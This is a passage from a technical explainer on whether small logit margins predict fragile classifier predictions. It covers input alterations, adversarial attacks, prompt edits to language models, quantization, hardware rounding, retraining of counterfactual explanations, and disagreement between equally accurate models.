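Kalita and Singh made six copies of each image: one rotated by 2 degrees, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint random noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. They ran the network on the original and on the copies, then combined the results into a consistency score:

consistency score = ½ × (share of copies that keep the predicted class) + ½ × (1 − average change in the top probability)

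Suppose a network's top probability is 0.90 on the original and 0.88, 0.92, 0.85, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95 on six copies, and it assigns one copy a different class. The share of copies that keep the class is 5/6 and the average change in top probability is 0.073, so the score is 0.88.

Computing the consistency score takes seven runs of the network, while the logit margin and the top probability take only one. The score is therefore worth computing only if it contains information that they lack.

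The study has 201 evaluations. The main group has 16 configurations, pairing each of four convolutional networks (a common design for images) with each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, two other sets of photographs, and OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans. Kalita and Singh froze the networks, keeping the internal representations learned from ImageNet, and trained only a new last layer. They also tested transformers (a newer design), networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, a mixed collection of 13 networks, and small ensembles that average several last layers. They ran every configuration three times with different random choices.

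### Finding mistakes

AUROC here measures how well each score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

| Networks | Evaluations | Top probability | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Mixed collection | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
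| Ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | not reported | 0.786 |

The logit margin ranks predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong, and the top probability does about equally well. The consistency score did worse than the top probability in all 16 frozen convolutional configurations and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The share of copies that keep the class, used alone, did worse still, at 0.700. This share can take only seven values, and most predictions, including many wrong ones, keep their class on all six copies.

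A small margin doesn't mean that a prediction is probably wrong, even when margins rank predictions well. One of the frozen networks misclassified 5.2% of the images in STL-10, one of the photograph datasets. Even if all these mistakes were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins, almost half of those images would be classified correctly.

The margin is also less useful among confident predictions. Each frozen convolutional run had about 600 predictions with a top probability of at least 0.90, and about 15 of them were wrong. Within this group, the AUROC of the margin fell to 0.773. The share of altered copies that keep the class had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing, so checking whether a confident prediction survives mild alterations is almost no help in judging whether it is right.

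### Why the extra runs add so little

Kalita and Singh call the change that an alteration causes in the whole list of logits the displacement. The consistency score depends only on the original logits and the six displacements. The original logits are available without any copies, so the displacements are the only new information the copies provide.

They prove that if correct and wrong predictions with the same original logits have the same distribution of displacements, no score that uses the copies can detect mistakes with a higher AUROC than the best score that uses the original logits alone.

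To see how nearly this condition holds, they divided the images in each of 84 frozen runs into ten groups by logit margin and tested whether the average displacement size separated correct predictions from wrong ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. So the alterations moved the logits of correct and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and which predictions flipped depended mostly on their margins.

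The size of a displacement does not include its direction, which could also differ between correct and wrong predictions. The share of copies that keep the class does depend on direction, but it reached only 0.535 within the same groups. Adding both measures to a model that already used the margin raised the AUROC by 0.003.

Altered copies can still be useful if the program averages their predictions instead of counting disagreements. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the class probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies. The top averaged probability detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the ordinary top probability, but averaging made no difference in the mixed collection. *A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals* (Fattahi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging over altered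 copies of pulse recordings also improved detection of an irregular heartbeat, by up to 8.5% in AUROC for one type of network and 0.7% for another.

### Mistakes with large margins

On the retinal scans, the AUROC of the margin was only 0.773, and many of the wrong predictions stayed the same when the scans were altered. One reason is that the training and test data contained the classes in different proportions. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The test data had equal numbers of all four classes. One frozen network recognised 12% of the test scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions on these scans were as stable as its other predictions.

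A network trained on such data learns to favour common classes, so a wrong prediction can have a large margin. A standard correction adds to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its share in the test data to its share in the training data. Here it raises the drusen logit relative to the normal one by ln(0.472/0.080) = 1.77. If the normal logit is 1.5 higher than the drusen logit before the correction, the drusen logit is 0.27 higher afterwards. Across the networks that Kalita and Singh tested on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%.

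Deliberately removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set produced the same problem. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but 82% of the alterations to those images left its predictions unchanged. When class proportions have changed since training, a large margin is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right.

### How far the logits must move

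Mistakes and fragile predictions differ in that no margin is large enough to rule out a mistake, but a large enough margin does rule out a flip. If an alteration changes the predicted class, then

logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the displacement

where the length is the ordinary Euclidean one. The proof uses the same fact as the earlier Lipschitz bound: a displacement of length m shrinks the gap between any two logits by at most √2 × m. Before the alteration, the original class led every rival by at least the logit margin, so a rival can catch up only if √2 × m is at least that large.

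With logits of 4, 2.5 and 1, the margin is 1.5, so a displacement of the logits must have a length of at least 1.5/√2 = 1.06 to change the class. The displacement (−0.75, 0.75, 0) has exactly this length and produces a tie at 3.25. A longer displacement may not change the class. For example, adding 5 to all three logits is a displacement of length 8.7, but the margin stays at 1.5.

The inequality uses no distance between inputs, so it holds for any classifier with logits and any alteration, including a rotation or a rewritten sentence. But measuring how far the logits move requires running the network on the altered input, which already shows whether the class has changed. Using the inequality to predict a change in advance therefore requires an estimate of how far the logits are likely to move.

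### A certificate from the margin alone

Kalita and Singh get this estimate from other images. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses measurements on a calibration sample to give a guarantee for new cases. For a failure level of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on each calibration image and its six altered copies. Record √2 times the longest of the six displacements, and call this number R.
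2. Sort the 1,000 values of R and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

If an alteration flips the prediction for a certified image, the inequality implies that the image's R is at least its margin, and therefore above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values. The chance that it ranks above the 951st is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

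The calibration images need no labels, because R depends only on logits. Processing a new image takes one run of the network, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

| Failure level | Images certified | Images certified but flipped | Highest share in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | less than 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded the failure level, but the guarantee is easy to meet because it limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified images that flip. With 23.2% of the images certified, the 5% level would allow more than a fifth of those to flip. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of the images, so the 5% limit would have held on average even if every one of them had flipped. Better evidence for the method is that fewer than one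 in a thousand certified images flipped at the 5% level.

Coverage is low because the threshold allows for an unusually long displacement in the worst possible direction. A typical alteration, by contrast, flipped only 5.4% of predictions in the frozen convolutional networks. Coverage was much higher where margins were large relative to the displacements, reaching 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

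At the 5% level, 98.9% of certified images were classified correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others. Part of this gap may come from differences between the datasets, since coverage varied so much between them. Most predictions without a large margin were again right.

The certificate covers only the six alterations at the strengths used in calibration, and it depends on new images coming from the same source as the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean images to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method certified less than 1% of them. None of the certified predictions flipped, but the guarantee no longer applied.

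### Inputs already pushed across the boundary

Looking for small margins will miss an attack that has pushed the input well past the boundary. In the earlier example, a faulty machine part with sensor readings (2, 1.1) had a score of 0.4 and was 0.08 from the boundary. Suppose someone tampers with the sensors so that they read (1.7, 0.7). The score becomes −2.1, so the part passes inspection, and it is now 0.42 from the boundary. An inspector who checks the smallest margins first is now less likely to check this part than before the tampering.

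Kalita and Singh ran PGD attacks on the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The training loss usually keeps rising after the image has crossed the boundary, so PGD makes the network more and more confident in the wrong class. The table shows how well two scores separated clean images from attacked ones, with low scores taken as a sign of attack:

| Largest change to a pixel | Top probability | Consistency score |
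|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The top probability was worse than guessing because attacked images usually had higher values than clean ones. The logit margin also did worse than the consistency score in every run. Flagging unusually confident predictions instead would have caught almost all the attacks at 8/255, but it would miss attacks such as FAB that stop just past the boundary.

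The attacked images have large logit margins, but their input margins must be small. If an attack of 2/255 changed the class, undoing it would restore the original class, so the input margin is at most 2/255. For these images, then, the logit margin is a poor substitute for the distance to the boundary.

The consistency score works here because mild alterations can partly undo an attack. Blurring or compression disturbs the attack's precise pattern of pixel changes, which moves the logits a long way. The inequality shows that a prediction with a large margin can't flip without such a large displacement. The displacement therefore adds information to the original logits, though it added little on clean images.

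The best detector in these tests used the same six alterations but measured how far they moved the network's last internal representation. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94.

An attacker who knows about the consistency score can try to avoid detection. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh ran an attack that also rewarded predictions that stayed the same under the six alterations. At 4/255, a strong reward reduced the AUROC of the consistency score from 0.81 to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98% without the reward. A weaker reward is more worrying in practice, because 70% of the attacks still worked and the AUROC fell to 0.67. Attacks designed for this defence could do better, and Kalita and Singh don't claim that the score provides security.

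### Noisy images

Random noise can also make a network confidently wrong. Kalita and Singh tested the networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a standard set of 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. Across all of them, the consistency score (AUROC 0.828) detected mistakes about as well as the top probability (AUROC 0.835).

The four kinds of noise were an exception. The average top probability on noisy images was 0.38 above the accuracy, and the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Comparing each image with a blurred copy worked best, reaching an AUROC of 0.878 against the margin's 0.753. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the prediction changes, the noise probably caused the original one. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score did about 0.04 worse than the margin.

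Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine the consistency measures with the margin and the top probability. On noisy images, the consistency measures raised the model's AUROC by 0.13 if it had learned from labelled images with the same corruption, by 0.067 if it had learned from other corruptions that included other kinds of noise, and by 0.009 if it had learned only from clean images. Kalita and Singh conclude that the consistency measures help only with a kind of change that the developers have already seen and labelled. This is slightly too strong, because the plain consistency score beat the margin on noisy images without this training. But someone has to know that the images are noisy to take advantage of this.

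Stronger alterations can make the score worse. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six alterations, the score's AUROC for detecting mistakes on clean images fell from 0.903 to 0.755. An alteration that flips many correct predictions no longer separates them from the wrong ones.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can work as a classifier if the answer must be one of a few options. It gives a logit to each option's label, such as A, B, C or D, and the option with the highest logit is its answer. *FragileFlow* uses an option margin, the logit margin measured from the correct option instead of the chosen one, so it is negative when the model's answer is wrong.

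Small margins help predict which correct answers will become wrong after a harmless edit. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French questions and altered versions of them. In all six, correct answers became wrong at the highest rate in the quarter of questions with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, under both light and heavy editing. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), the margin on the original question predicted which of a Qwen model's correct answers would become wrong after a rewrite, with an AUROC of 0.869.

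Measuring how far the rewrite moved the model's internal representations raised this AUROC to 0.907. This movement was almost useless for finding mistakes in Kalita and Singh's tests, but flips depend directly on it. The improvement has little practical value, because measuring the movement requires running the model on the rewritten question, which also gives the new answer. An estimate based on a linear approximation halfway through the model had an AUROC of 0.683, much worse than the margin alone.

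Editing questions can also change how often a model is right at a given confidence. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-14B was right on 51% of the original questions where its top probability was between 0.4 and 0.5. On heavily edited questions in the same range, it was right on 34%, although its average confidence was about 46% in both cases.

**A shift in one direction.** Some changes to a prompt move most margins the same way. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and added irrelevant text to the prompt. If a positive margin means "yes" and a negative one "no", the new margin was approximately

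new margin = a × old margin + b

where a and b are constants. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.4. A "yes" with a margin of 0.3 moves to −0.16 and becomes a "no". A "no" with a margin of −0.3 moves to −0.64, further from the boundary than before. Both answers started equally close to it, but only the "yes" was fragile under this change. Flips were still most common at small margins.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that such shifts are a major cause of fragile answers. They use the feature-space margin, again measured from the correct class. Their certificate compares this margin with the average shift that random alterations cause, plus an allowance for variation around that average.

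For example, suppose an answer has a margin of 2, and alterations lower it by 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 10% of the alterations can move the margin more than 0.3/√0.1 = 0.95 away from its average. The answer can't be certified because its margin is below the required 1.5 + 0.95 = 2.45. If a correction to the model reduced the average drop to 0.2 and left the standard deviation unchanged, a margin of 1.15 would be enough.

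Zhou and colleagues tested three models on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 altered versions of each example. Format changes altered the prompt's numbering and punctuation, while text changes added typos, invisible characters or markup. The correction was a simple formula that predicts the shift in each logit and subtracts it.

| Model | Alteration | Accuracy lost | Certified | Certified after correction |
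|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Format | 26.2% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo | Format | 16.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen | Format | 17.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama | Text | 21.3% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo | Text | 26.9% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen | Text | 2.8% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The losses are relative to accuracy on the original prompts, and they overstate the loss on a typical task because Zhou and colleagues chose tasks on which alterations had lowered accuracy. The certificates are meant to identify prompts for which the model answers at least 90% of the altered versions correctly. In the tests, the models answered nearly all the altered versions of certified prompts correctly, so the method probably leaves many robust answers uncertified. In tasks with more than two classes, computing the margin generally requires knowing the correct answer, which limits the method's use on new questions.

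Removing a predictable part of the movement made more answers certifiable for every model, which supports the claim about systematic shifts. This correction also lowered accuracy on the original prompts by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the type of alteration.

**Training on small margins.** *FragileFlow* uses the option margin to improve a model instead of to flag its answers. During training, each altered question gets a weight of

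1 / (1 + exp((margin − γ) / κ))

where γ sets the width of a band around the boundary and κ sets how gradually the weight falls outside it. With γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, a wrong answer with a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.98, a correct answer with a margin of 0.2 has 0.83, and a correct answer with a margin of 3 has 0.02. The method records how much probability goes from each correct option to each wrong one, using these weights, and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is especially large when several options lose probability to the same rival.

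The experiments combined three language models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and three existing training methods. The alterations were typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing answer option in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the average gain over all 18 was 2.7 percentage points. Most of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs, but their consistency suggests a real effect. It is less clear that the margin weights caused it, because the main ablation removed a separate term that keeps predictions stable, not the weights.

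The results were weaker for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Under PGD attacks of 1/255, the penalty reduced the weighted flow of probability to wrong classes, but accuracy on the attacked images changed by less than half a percentage point. On two of the three image datasets, accuracy on the worst class stayed at or near zero.

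## What a small margin says when the model changes

Developers retrain a classifier when new data arrives, compress it to save memory, or move it to different hardware. Each of these changes can alter its prediction for the same input.

### The condition for a flip

Suppose a classifier predicts class A, and let g be A's score minus a rival's score. If a change to the model makes this gap g + Δ, the rival overtakes A exactly when Δ < −g, meaning the gap has shrunk by more than its original size. With two classes, the only gap is the margin, so the prediction flips when the scores shift towards the other class by more than the margin.

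The margin doesn't determine Δ, which can differ between inputs. For example, a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x) = x₂ has the horizontal axis as its decision boundary. If retraining changes f(x) to x₂ − 0.1x₁, the boundary tilts.

| Point | Margin before | Upward movement of the boundary there | Score after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 2) | 2 | 3 | −1 | flips |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | holds |

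Only the point with four times the margin flips. A guarantee based on the largest movement at either point would require a margin above 3, so it would cover neither point.

### Boundary displacement in compressed image classifiers

Quantization compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so most weights shift slightly and the boundary shifts with them. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, compares this shift with the input's distance to the boundary. Let g be the gap between the top two logits before quantization, g_Q the gap between the same two logits afterwards, and ‖∇g‖ the length of the original gap's gradient with respect to the input. With the linear approximation that DeepFool uses,

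distance = |g| / ‖∇g‖

displacement = |g_Q − g| / ‖∇g‖

If g is 2, g_Q is −1 and the gradient has length 4, then the distance is 0.5 and the displacement is 0.75. The displacement is 1.5 times the distance, so the boundary has moved further than the input was from it.

The gradient cancels in this ratio, leaving |g_Q − g| / |g|. So if the gap for a single input shrinks and the ratio is above 1, the runner-up has overtaken the original class, even though the distance and the displacement are both approximations. But, as with altered inputs, measuring the change already shows whether the prediction flipped.

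The ratio is more useful for comparing quantized networks. Kiselev divides the median displacement on a calibration set by the median distance to get one number per network. On three sets of small images, this number had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the share of new predictions that flipped. High correlations are easy to get here because using fewer bits increases both the ratio and the share of flips. They also don't show which individual predictions will flip.

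Kiselev's tests on CIFAR-10 give more information about individual predictions. They measured flips among the 20% of images with the smallest logit margins before quantization. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Network | Bits per weight | Flips among all images | Flips among the 20% | Share of all flips that fall in the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on a subset | 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | over 99% |
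| Small, trained on a subset | 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| Small, trained on a subset | 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |
| Larger, trained on the full set | 6 | 5.3% | 24.5% | 92% |

When quantization is mild, nearly all the predictions that flip have small margins. With 3 bits, the scores move so much that most flips happen outside the low-margin group. The small network was only about 55% accurate and the larger one about 70%, so more accurate networks may have far fewer flips.

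Kiselev also used limits on displacement and other boundary measures to decide how many bits to keep. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 4 bits were enough under a rule based on accuracy and flips. The stricter rule with the boundary limits required 8, which reduced flips from 0.94% to 0.22%. Keeping more bits would usually reduce flips however the number was chosen, so this result doesn't show that the boundary measures are the best way to choose it.

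### Compressed language models

Compression can change many of a language model's answers while its accuracy barely moves. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. They call these changes flips. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip rates by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

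They explain the flips with the top margin, the probability of the model's most likely answer option minus that of its second most likely. Answers with a small top margin changed more often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama2-70b's average top margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantizing it with one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

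Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which helps keep accuracy stable. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after the model changes, about 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If 40% of those 53 become correct, the model gains 21 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

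**How many decisions change.** In a later study, Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Here each decision is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. For small changes, the share of decisions that flip is approximately

flip rate ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average size of the change in margin

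Suppose 1% of decisions have a logit margin below 0.1, which is a density of 0.1 per unit of margin. If compression changes the margins by 0.2 on average, about 2% of decisions are close enough to flip. Assuming half of the changes go towards the boundary, about 1% flip. The measured split was close to this assumption, as the median share of changes towards the boundary was 50.4% among fragile decisions.

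The formula fails for large changes. When Almeida Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, 94 to 100% of decisions flipped, so even large margins gave almost no protection. The formula also leaves out cases where a third token overtakes the top two, and these cases grow faster than the overall divergence between the models.

The damage from quantization depends on the margin as well as the number of bits. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) studied networks that decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. When quantized to 2 bits, one network made harmful flips on 22% of the pairs whose scores were closest to the decision threshold, but on only 0.006% of pairs more than 0.1 away from it.

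**Margin relative to noise.** Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that a developer can choose the better one. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. They treat quantization as random noise added to this difference, with standard deviation σ, which gives

chance of a flip = Φ(−margin / σ)

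where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A margin of 0.5σ gives a 31% chance of a flip, σ gives 16%, and 2σ gives 2.3%. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below 2σ.

The calculation divides every margin in a model by the same σ, so it ranks comparisons in the same order as the plain margin. This ranking separated flips from other comparisons with an AUROC of 0.927. The value of σ affects the estimate of how many flips to expect. In one family of reward models, the share of comparisons with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest, and the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

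The predicted flip rate was too high in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45% of the observed rate, but it was sometimes too low for general language models that judged pairs of answers directly. In the worst case, the formula predicted 23.6% flips and Shewale and colleagues observed 37.6%. These judges flipped decisions with margins of three to five σ, which should almost never happen under Gaussian noise. It therefore isn't always safe to use a single average noise level to identify stable decisions.

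*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work that found quantization lowers confidence most on examples where the model was already unsure. The logits don't necessarily move further on those examples, because the same change in logits can have a larger effect on their probabilities. With two classes, lowering the logit margin by 0.5 takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.92.

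When a prediction flips, the new answer is usually one that already scored almost as high as the old one. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that quantized language-model agents mostly repeated failures the original models made occasionally, and that only 0.18% of the failures were new.

### Rounding errors on different hardware

Even an uncompressed language model can give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, which should be repeatable because it always picks the most probable token.

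The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for this example.

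The order of such additions depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the server handles at once (the batch size). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies the dependence on batch size as a main reason language-model services look random to users.

These errors matter most when the two likeliest tokens are nearly tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model output "have". The logit margin was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size a single rounding step would be enough to remove the first run's margin.

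Near-ties are common in long answers. Almeida Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens in a median of 1.16% of greedy choices in BF16, or about 12 in a 1,000-token answer. After one choice changes, the model continues from different text, so later tokens can differ even where the original margins were large.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On 500 mathematics problems, a reasoning model's text diverged between settings on over 90% of problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across settings, so most divergences did not change whether the answer was right. The standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a harder competition test, but that test has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

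Their remedy reduces the changes rather than increasing the margins. It stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32.

Rounding also makes the effect of compression harder to measure, because it flips some predictions even when the model isn't compressed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that measures this background rate by changing the software, restarting it or changing the batch, then reports only the additional flips caused by quantization.

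### Counterfactual explanations after retraining

Retraining can move the boundary much further than rounding does. This matters for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to an input that would produce a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that the model would accept the same application with less debt. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant reapplies with less debt, the new model may still reject the application.

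Earlier researchers had suggested choosing counterfactuals further from the original input, expecting them to be further past the boundary. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) argue that this is reliable only for linear models. In a deep network, moving away from one part of the boundary can bring the input closer to another.

Suppose a model accepts applications with a value between 3 and 5, and an applicant has a value of 2. Changing the value to 4 leaves the application 1 away from both boundaries. Changing the value to 4.9 is a larger change but leaves the application only 0.1 from rejection. Black and colleagues prove that this problem can occur in a network with just one hidden layer.

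A counterfactual's distance to the boundary isn't enough to tell whether it will still work after the model is retrained. In one example, two networks trained on the same two-dimensional data from different random starting weights have boundaries that are close together in some places and far apart in others. The second network can therefore classify two counterfactuals differently even if they are equally far from the first network's boundary.

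Black and colleagues trained a network on each of six datasets, including credit applications and medical records, and generated counterfactuals with several methods. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds, and another 100 with one training example removed each time. The invalidation rate is the share of counterfactual predictions that a retrained network changes.

Among the existing methods, invalidation rates for counterfactuals reached 94%. The size of the change from the original input explained little of the variation in these rates, with an R² between 0.01 and 0.17 depending on the dataset. This is evidence against using the size of the change as a sign of stability, but it doesn't directly test distance to the boundary. Methods that minimize the change tend to produce counterfactuals just past the boundary, so their high invalidation rates are consistent with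 predictions being fragile when margins are small.

As a remedy, Black and colleagues propose Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for an input where the network is more confident and its output changes more slowly. Their supporting theorem covers only retraining of the last layer. It uses the local Lipschitz constant and the network's confidence to bound how much the network's average gradients, which indicate the direction of the nearby boundary, can change. It does not directly bound the invalidation rate.

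The method maximises the average probability of the desired class at ten points on the straight line from an all-zero input to the candidate, because measuring the slopes directly would take too much computation. The table shows its effect on counterfactuals generated with PGD. The size of the change is the l2 distance from the original input.

| Dataset | Invalidated by a new seed | With Stable Neighbor Search | Size of change | Size with Stable Neighbor Search |
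|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 94% | 16% | 1.36 | 3.60 |
| German Credit | 61% | 12% | 1.02 | 3.03 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 24% | 11% | 0.75 | 2.78 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 11% | 0% | 0.32 | 1.79 |

The counterfactuals became much more stable but required input changes two to six times as large. The method both increases confidence and favours slower changes in the output, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

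### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on many inputs. In a two-class problem, whenever two models disagree, exactly one is wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of inputs, they might make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different ones and disagree on 40%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures how much predictions vary among models that are almost as accurate as a chosen baseline. Ambiguity is the share of predictions that at least one of these models changes, and discrepancy is the largest share that any single model changes. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports the earlier paper's results for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the baseline could change over 17% of the predictions,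 and 44% of predictions depended on which model was chosen. These figures describe the most different models in the set, so they don't measure how often ordinary retraining would change a prediction.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how ordinary retraining changes predictions on nine chemistry datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same training data. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of test cases.

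Disagreements between retrained networks can't all be concentrated in a small group of inputs with small margins. In a two-class problem, if a fraction p of retrained networks puts an input in the first class, two independently retrained networks disagree on that input with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. On BACE, one of the chemistry datasets, the networks disagreed on 16.1% of test molecules. The 20% of molecules with the smallest margins, averaged over many retrainings, can account for at most 10 of those 16.1 percentage points, so at least 38% of the disagreements must involve other molecules.

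Prastalo and Jablonka also tested whether one additional network could identify predictions likely to change in later retrainings. The 30% of cases where this network's output differed most from the original's included 58 to 100% of the flips, depending on the dataset. Ranking cases by this difference did better than ranking them by entropy on all nine datasets. With two classes, entropy and the margin rank cases in the same order, so retraining once is then a better guide to stability than a single network's margin.

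The margin can change a lot between equally good models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models with similar overall performance that make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. In logits, the margin is 2.28 under the first model and 0.41 under the second. Someone with only the first model would think this prediction was far from changing.

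Large margins also give limited protection against carefully chosen changes to the training data. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) searched for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Confident predictions generally required more removals, but many moderately or highly confident ones flipped after relatively few. In one case, removing a single example was enough. Random changes to the data would rarely remove exactly those examples, so this is a stricter test than ordinary retraining.

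Averaging several networks can make predictions more stable. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging networks trained on different random samples of the data reduced disagreement by 40 to 54%. Averaging networks trained on the same sample from different starting weights did not reliably reduce it, probably because a new sample would shift all of those networks similarly.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines the average margin across a group of networks with a measure of how much each network's prediction varies when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. The combined score determines which cases go to a human expert. In tests on language tasks and tabular data, auditing a group of networks this way left substantially fewer wrong predictions unchecked than auditing a single network,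 but sent moderately more cases to the expert. Some mistakes will still go unnoticed, because equally accurate networks can all be confidently wrong about the same input.

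## How the choice of distance changes which predictions look fragile

Changing the distance function can change which prediction looks most fragile, even when the classifier and inputs stay the same, because the input closest to the decision boundary under one distance may not be the closest under another. Retraining also changes which predictions are fragile, but it does so by moving the boundary.

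### When the choice makes no difference

For a linear classifier with two classes, every norm ranks the inputs in the same order, because the denominator in |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q does not depend on the input x. For any two inputs A and B, it cancels:

distance of A / distance of B = |f(A)| / |f(B)|

If A is half as far from the boundary as B in l2, it is also half as far in l1 and in l-infinity.

The proof covers every norm, because each has a dual norm that turns w into a single number. For example, doubling the weight of changes to the first feature gives a new norm and a new denominator, but the inputs stay in the same order. Allowing changes only in certain directions also preserves the order. In l2, the denominator becomes the length of the part of w that lies in those directions, which is the same for every input. If that length is zero, no allowed change can move any input to the boundary.

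The result holds only if the boundary is a single flat piece, the size of a change doesn't depend on where the change starts, and no limit on the inputs blocks the shortest step. Images can violate the last condition because a black pixel can't get any darker.

### Two points that change places

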